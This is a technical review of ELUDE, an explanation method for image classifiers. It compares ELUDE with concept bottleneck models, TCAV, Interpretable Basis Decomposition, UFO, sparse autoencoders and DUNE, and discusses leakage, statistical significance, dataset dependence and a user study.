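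Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect instead that agreement is low because the model depends on its continuous scores. They point out that Koh and colleagues lost accuracy when they tried to binarize the scores with a sigmoid. The error did rise, from 19.9% to 22.4%, but a sigmoid only squashes the scores into probabilities, which are still continuous. Koh and colleagues suspected that the squashing made training harder.

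The 2026 audit tested rounding directly. On a joint bottleneck model trained with uniform labels, a linear classifier named the species correctly 69.0% of the time from the continuous attribute scores and 68.5% of the time from the rounded ones. That model had a different backbone and a λ of 3, but the result makes it doubtful that continuous values account for most of ELUDE's missing 70%.

### Does the bottleneck model rely more on attributes?

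The ELUDE paper takes the higher agreement and the lower rank as signs that the bottleneck model relies more on attributes than the standard ResNet18 does. The difference in agreement is 2.8 percentage points, or about 32 test images. If one treats the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.294\times0.706}{1159}+\frac{0.266\times0.734}{1159}}\approx 0.019$$

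so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Both models were presumably tested on the same photos, and a paired comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

The most important attributes are also nearly the same for both models. For each model, the paper lists the ten attributes that most often rank in the top ten for a species, and the two lists share nine. Both networks usually predict the true species, so the attribute part may mostly be learning how CUB's labels relate to its species, regardless of the network. Fitting it to the true species instead of the network's predictions would show how much of the 29.4% is specific to the model.

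The ranks are hard to compare because the networks have different backbones and feature vectors of different lengths. Koh and colleagues built their CUB models on Inception-v3, not ResNet18. Rank 8 is 7% of the bottleneck model's 112 numbers, and rank 32 is 6% of ResNet18's 512. A better control would have been the standard model that Koh and colleagues trained without the attribute labels, which has the same Inception-v3 backbone as the bottleneck model and a layer of the same size.

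### Where the accuracy comes from

Bottleneck models can still have leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on the per-photo labels, a linear classifier could identify the species from its rounded attribute scores 52.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% from the true labels. The predicted zeros and ones therefore carried more information about the species than the labels they were supposed to match, and rounding alone can't fix this. Some of the extra information may be legitimate, since a network can average out the mistakes of individual crowdworkers.

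To find the source, the audit varied how much of the image each attribute score could depend on. It trained the attribute scores without species labels, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to the frozen scores. All four networks below learned from the uniform labels.

| Area behind each local feature | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
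| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary attribute scores comes from outside the local patch. Joint training added more, raising species accuracy with 33-pixel patches to 55.0% while attribute accuracy fell to 70.6%. They caution that swapping the backbone may change more than the visible area. They also describe the 42.8% as close to the 37.5% that the true labels support, but the 42.8% comes from a network trained on uniform labels, while the 37.5% is a limit for per-photo labels. The same network trained on per-photo labels reached only 25.2%.

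A score based on a small patch could still depend on the wrong part of the bird. With uniform labels, the patch behind an attribute score was near the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. The network often used the head to score attributes of the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. With per-photo labels, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

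### Building in an unlabelled channel

If the labelled attributes are incomplete, a bottleneck model must either lose accuracy or encode the missing information in its attribute predictions. Koh and colleagues suggested adding a side channel from the image to the class, but warned that it might duplicate the attributes. Zabounidis and colleagues studied networks with such a channel. Unlike ELUDE's remainder, the channel affects the model's decision.

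The gain is largest when many attributes are missing. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* cuts CUB's 112 attributes to 22 and adds 20 learned variables, which recover accuracy that comparable models without them lose. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a model with a side channel kept nearly the same accuracy with up to 55% of the attributes removed. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model still uses the remaining attributes. That paper randomly switches the channel off during training to keep the model from relying on it too much. With weak switching, the model no longer relied enough on attributes once about 40% of them were removed.

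Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a simple measure of how much a model's predictions depend on the channel. They run the model normally, then again with the channel's output replaced by something that doesn't depend on the image, and count how often the predicted class stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low. Penalising the difference between the two runs during training improved the score.

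Another test, used in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), is to overwrite a model's attributes with correct values and with deliberately wrong ones. If the model bypasses its attributes, neither should change its predictions much. Leakage scores can miss such a bypass. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for one design, but only because that design predicts the class from the image rather than from its attributes.

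One can roughly apply Debot and Marra's measure to ELUDE's own explanation of the CUB bottleneck model. The explanation matches the model's predictions on 29.4% of the photos without the remainder and on over 80% with it. The two versions can predict the same species only where both match the model (at most 29.4% of the photos) or both differ from it (less than 20%). Switching off the remainder therefore changes more than half of the explanation's predictions.

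However, a model may rely heavily on its side channel even when the channel contains only labelled information. Debot and Marra give the example of a class that depends on exactly one of two attributes being present. The two labels determine the class completely, but no linear formula can express the rule, so a model with a linear final layer has to use its side channel. ELUDE's attribute part is also linear, so its remainder could be capturing combinations of attributes that people have already labelled.

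## How does ELUDE differ from TCAV and other concept-based methods?

Like ELUDE, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) explains a network with attributes, but it tests them one at a time and looks for them inside the network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to measure whether a class score is sensitive to an attribute, for example whether stripes raise a network's score for "zebra".

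### How TCAV works

To test for stripes, the user collects a set of photos of striped things and a set of random photos. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 photos from a search engine. The network processes both sets, and TCAV records the activations (the numbers the network computes) at a layer l that the user chooses.

TCAV then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped photos from those of the random ones. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped photos.

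The next step uses photos of the class itself. For each photo x of class k, TCAV calculates how quickly the class score h_k changes as the activations f_l(x) move along v:

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v$$

This number, a directional derivative, is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of the class's photos for which it is positive:

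$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of photos of class } k \text{ with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of photos of class } k}$$

If the derivative is positive for 170 of 200 zebra photos, the score is 0.85.

Even two random sets of photos produce a vector, because a linear classifier can nearly always separate a few dozen photos using thousands of activations. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and halve the usual significance threshold to reduce false positives.

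The test guards against a vector that depends on the particular random photos, but not against a poor choice of striped photos. If most of the striped photos show fabric, the vector may partly represent fabric in all 500 runs. Kim and colleagues also inspected some vectors by sorting photos by their similarity to each vector. Among photos of stripes, pinstripes were the most similar to a vector for "CEO".

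ELUDE uses the feature vector, the layer at which a ResNet18 class score is a weighted sum of the activations. If TCAV is applied at this layer, the derivative along v is the same for every photo, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A single vector can give intermediate scores only at an earlier layer.

### Sensitivity and coverage

TCAV's score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a derivative barely above zero has the same effect as a large one. A score of 0.85 for stripes therefore doesn't mean that stripes explain 85% of the zebra predictions. Adding up the scores of several attributes doesn't give a total either, because related attributes, such as brown hair and black hair, have overlapping vectors. Someone who tests stripes, hooves and grass and gets three significant results still can't tell whether the network also relies on something else. ELUDE gives the percentage of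 predictions that the labelled attributes explain together, such as 46.2% for the 16 scene categories, and leaves a remainder to inspect. But it needs thousands of images that people have labelled for every attribute, whereas TCAV needs a few dozen examples of a single attribute.

ELUDE's attribute part never checks whether the network encodes an attribute, so it can credit "sky" with predictions that depend on a bright upper half of the picture. TCAV looks for a direction in the network's activations that represents the attribute, then measures how the class score changes when the activations move in that direction. It can make the same mistake, since a vector learned from photos of sky may partly represent brightness. But one could still run TCAV on each attribute with a large weight in ELUDE, to see whether the class score changes in the direction the weight implies.

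### Splitting a class's weights into attributes

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) is closer to ELUDE, because it also produces a list of attributes and a leftover part. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, decompose the weights of the classifier's final layer instead of fitting its predictions:

$$w_k=s_1q_1+s_2q_2+\dots+s_nq_n+r_k,\qquad s_i>0$$

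Here w_k is the list of weights for class k, each q is a direction in feature space for one attribute, and r_k is the residual. To find the directions, IBD trains a linear classifier for each attribute on images in which people have outlined that attribute. It then builds the sum one attribute at a time, adding the one that shrinks the residual most while keeping all the coefficients positive.

Multiplying both sides by an image's feature vector splits the class score into contributions. For one photo of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 20.99%, followed by "palm" (7.57%), "tail" (6.60%), "brush" (5.72%), "sculpture" (5.17%), "sheep" (4.53%) and "flower" (3.44%). The residual contributed the remaining 45.97%. Gardeners often cut topiary into animal shapes, which may explain "tail" and "sheep".

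For a ResNet50 scene classifier and 660 attributes, IBD's mean residual was 65.9%. The ELUDE paper wrongly cites this figure as the percentage of neurons that IBD explains. The figure measures what IBD leaves unexplained, and it isn't a percentage of neurons. Zhou and colleagues warned that even a vast list of attributes might not bring the residual close to zero, because a network may use features that don't match any natural human concept. They suggested that describing such features might take new methods, and ELUDE's remainder is an attempt at one.

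IBD leaves a separate residual for every class, which for ResNet18 and the 365 scenes means 365 lists of 512 numbers. ELUDE also has a remainder for each class, but each one is a weighted mixture of the same r directions, so a reader has 8 or 64 features to look at. IBD's terms, including the residual, always add up to the exact class score, while ELUDE's two parts together still get some predictions wrong. One could probably compress IBD's residuals into a few shared directions as well, with a similar loss of accuracy.

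### Do negative weights help?

Zhou and colleagues allowed only positive coefficients because they thought the absence of something was harder to understand than its presence. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ELUDE's negative weights let attributes explain more of the model.

Allowing negative weights doesn't increase what ELUDE's attribute part can predict. Only the differences between class scores matter, so one can add the same number to an attribute's weights for all classes until none is negative. But this would turn a single negative weight for "sky" in the indoor sports category into 15 positive weights, one for each of the other categories. An L1 penalty is much smaller for the single negative weight, so allowing negative weights probably does help in practice.

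The ELUDE paper compares the two methods on six randomly chosen scenes, using the same 660 attributes for both. These are the six most important attributes for three of the scenes:

| Scene | IBD | ELUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor movie theater | silver screen, stage, television stand, barrels, TV monitor, seat | silver screen, microphone, stage, seat, windowpane, curtain |
| Science museum | case, wing, drawing, skeleton, video player, bell | pedestal, case, step, windowpane, ceiling, sky |
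| Embassy | streetlight, windows, balcony, curb, mosque, slats | building, stairway, box, board, hedge, floor |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ELUDE and IBD tend to identify the same important attributes, at least among those with positive weights. The overlap seems weaker than that, since the lists share three attributes for the movie theater, one for the museum and none for the embassy. "Sky" presumably has a negative weight for the museum, so IBD could not have used it. ELUDE's lists also contain more everyday attributes, such as floor and ceiling, which the researchers explain by the L1 penalty.

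In their 2023 framework, *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations with and without IBD's restriction to positive weights generally had no attributes in common. For "kitchen", IBD's list included stove, refrigerator and kitchen island, while the unrestricted list began with grandstand, coffee maker and backpack. Negative weights may improve the match with the classifier, but most readers would learn more from IBD's list.

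### One formula for all three methods

*UFO* treats an explanation as two steps, from the network's features to attributes and from attributes to the network's output, and combines the errors of both:

$$\min\ \lambda_1 L_{mimic}+\lambda_2 L_{align}$$

L_align measures how badly the features predict the attribute labels, and L_mimic measures how badly the attributes predict the output. TCAV has λ₁ = 0 because it fits its vectors only to the attribute labels. ELUDE has λ₂ = 0 because it fits its weights only to the predicted classes. IBD involves both steps. However, the formula leaves out half of TCAV and half of ELUDE, because it has no term for the directional derivative that connects TCAV's vectors to a class or for ELUDE's remainder.

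Ramaswamy and colleagues also used *UFO* to generate new explanations under six settings, which combined three types of attribute with two targets. The attributes could be binary labels, probabilities or unrestricted numbers, and the explanation had to match either all of the classifier's scores or just its predicted class. For each class, they compared the ten most important attributes under each pair of settings. The two lists typically shared two attributes for the indoor/outdoor classifier, and one for the 16 categories and for the 20 scenes most common in ADE20k.

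Part of this disagreement comes from the set-up. The researchers first removed attributes that correlated strongly with others, and did so separately for labels, probabilities and numbers. One setting may therefore have kept "bed" and another "pillow", which would count as a disagreement.

But even settings with the same candidate attributes gave very different lists. With binary labels, the top three for "bedroom" were bed, building (with a negative weight) and pillow when the explanation had to match all the scores. They were cap, buffet and saucepan when it had to match only the predicted class, as in ELUDE. ELUDE itself would not necessarily choose the same attributes, because *UFO* limits the number of attributes across all classes together. An explanation much closer to ELUDE's gave bed, cup, tapestry, lamp and blind.

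### How far can one trust the attribute lists?

That bedroom list comes from *Overlooked Factors*, which Ramaswamy and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. They tested several methods, including a baseline that works the same way as ELUDE's attribute part, so its results apply directly to ELUDE.

One of their tests kept the scene classifier the same and changed the probe dataset from ADE20k to Pascal. The baseline's lists changed a lot:

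| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The network is the same in both columns, so the differences must come from the images and their labels. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. A list from ELUDE therefore describes how the classifier behaves on one collection of photos, and may not hold for another. Some of the difference could be noise, especially for scenes the classifier rarely predicts. Comparing lists from two halves of ADE20k would show how much of it is noise.

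TCAV's vectors also changed between datasets. For 32 attributes that were reasonably common in both datasets, the two vectors for the same attribute had a mean cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the vectors had very little in common. Yet each detected its attribute well in its own dataset. This is a bigger problem for TCAV than for ELUDE, which has no attribute vectors. The same class score could rise along one vector and fall along the other.

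### Attributes that are harder to learn than classes

If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, it should find toilets at least as easy to recognise as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by training linear models to predict attributes from a network's features. They scored attributes and classes by normalised average precision, which measures how well the right images are ranked above the others and adjusts for how common each attribute or class is.

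| | Median for attributes | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%. IBD explained it with five concepts that were all harder to learn than the class itself: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

The comparison favours the classes, because their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, while the attribute scores come from a linear model on top of existing features. The bird labels are also noisy, which lowers the attribute scores. Even so, the gap is large enough to be a concern for ELUDE, which can give a large weight to an attribute that the network barely detects. The *UFO* results are somewhat reassuring, because explanations based on binary labels, as in ELUDE, tended to use attributes that were larger, more common and easier to learn than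 those in the other settings.

### Can people use the lists?

The same paper reports a study with 125 people recruited online. Participants saw a photo, marked which attributes it contained, and guessed which of four classes the classifier had chosen. The interface used the baseline's weights to calculate a score for each class from the marked attributes. A comparison group saw ten example images per class and no attributes.

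| Explanation | Share of attributes recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 attributes | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 attributes | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The study only used photos for which the explanation, given the correct labels, picked the same class as the classifier. So someone who marked every attribute correctly could have got every answer right by choosing the class with the highest score. Participants did only 4.8 points better with attributes than with example images. With about 31 people per group and the reported spread of results, that gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be chance.

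These results apply to the attribute part of ELUDE's explanations, because the study's explanations had the same form. ELUDE uses six attributes for indoor/outdoor, well within what participants could handle, and 29 for the 16 categories, close to the researchers' recommended limit of 32. The study didn't include unlabelled features, so it provides no evidence on whether people can use them.

### Learning the features first and naming them later

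Much of the vision research from 2025 and 2026 reverses ELUDE's order, learning features without labels first and then looking for names for them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns a feature vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Because only a few features are active for each image, each feature is more likely to stand for a single thing. ELUDE's unlabelled features don't have to be sparse, so one can mix them freely without changing any score.

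Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also automated the naming of learned features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A multimodal language model described the images that most activated each learned feature. Another language model summarised the descriptions into short phrases and discarded phrases that were vague or not visual. The method then approximates each image's features as a sum of CLIP's text vectors for a few of these phrases, drops the remainder, and predicts the class from the sum.

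Across 11 tasks, the average accuracy was 86.97%, 0.41 points below that of a linear classifier on the full features. This suggests the discarded part of the features matters little for accuracy, but it doesn't show that the names are right. For example, the most important phrases for one picture of a Tibetan terrier included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that general-purpose models may struggle to describe specialised images such as skin tumours.

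*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well learned features match human labels by pairing each attribute in CUB, a bird dataset, with up to three features. These features matched the labels much less closely than a linear classifier trained on them could, so individual features captured only part of the attribute information in the network.

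They then edited photos to change one attribute at a time, for example by making a solid belly striped, and checked whether the matching features responded. With one type of autoencoder, longer lists of features matched the labels better but responded much less reliably to the edits. A feature can therefore match a label statistically without encoding the attribute. The same kind of edit would be a good test for ELUDE. One could replace the castle in a photo with an ordinary house and see whether the "castle" feature changes.

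ELUDE can also be confused with ELUDe ("explicit, lossless, unsupervised disentanglement"), an unrelated method that splits individual neurons and uses no labels. Bağci, Schiele and colleagues (2026) introduced ELUDe in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, and have since renamed both the method and the paper *DUNE* (2026).

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as dogs, violins and oceans. DUNE collects the images or image regions that activate the neuron most and calculates how much each number in the previous layer contributed to that activation. It groups cases with similar contributions and creates one subunit per group. Then it divides the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits so that their values always add up to the original.

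On the vision network DINOv2, accuracy with DUNE therefore stayed at 84.3%, while accuracy with sparse autoencoders ranged from 77.6% to almost 84.3%. The autoencoder that lost the least accuracy had some of the least coherent features. Bağcı and colleagues also report that DUNE's features were more similar across repeated runs than those of the most stable autoencoder (91.7% against 86.9%). But this comparison favours DUNE, because the autoencoders started from different random values each time and DUNE has no random start.

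Any division of the weights would preserve the exact sum, so the sum isn't evidence that the subunits are meaningful. Subunits of different neurons may also duplicate each other, and DUNE doesn't name them. Naming them all would be a lot of work, because there are eight times as many subunits as DINOv2's 768 original numbers, and a user still wouldn't know how many of a classifier's predictions those names can reproduce.
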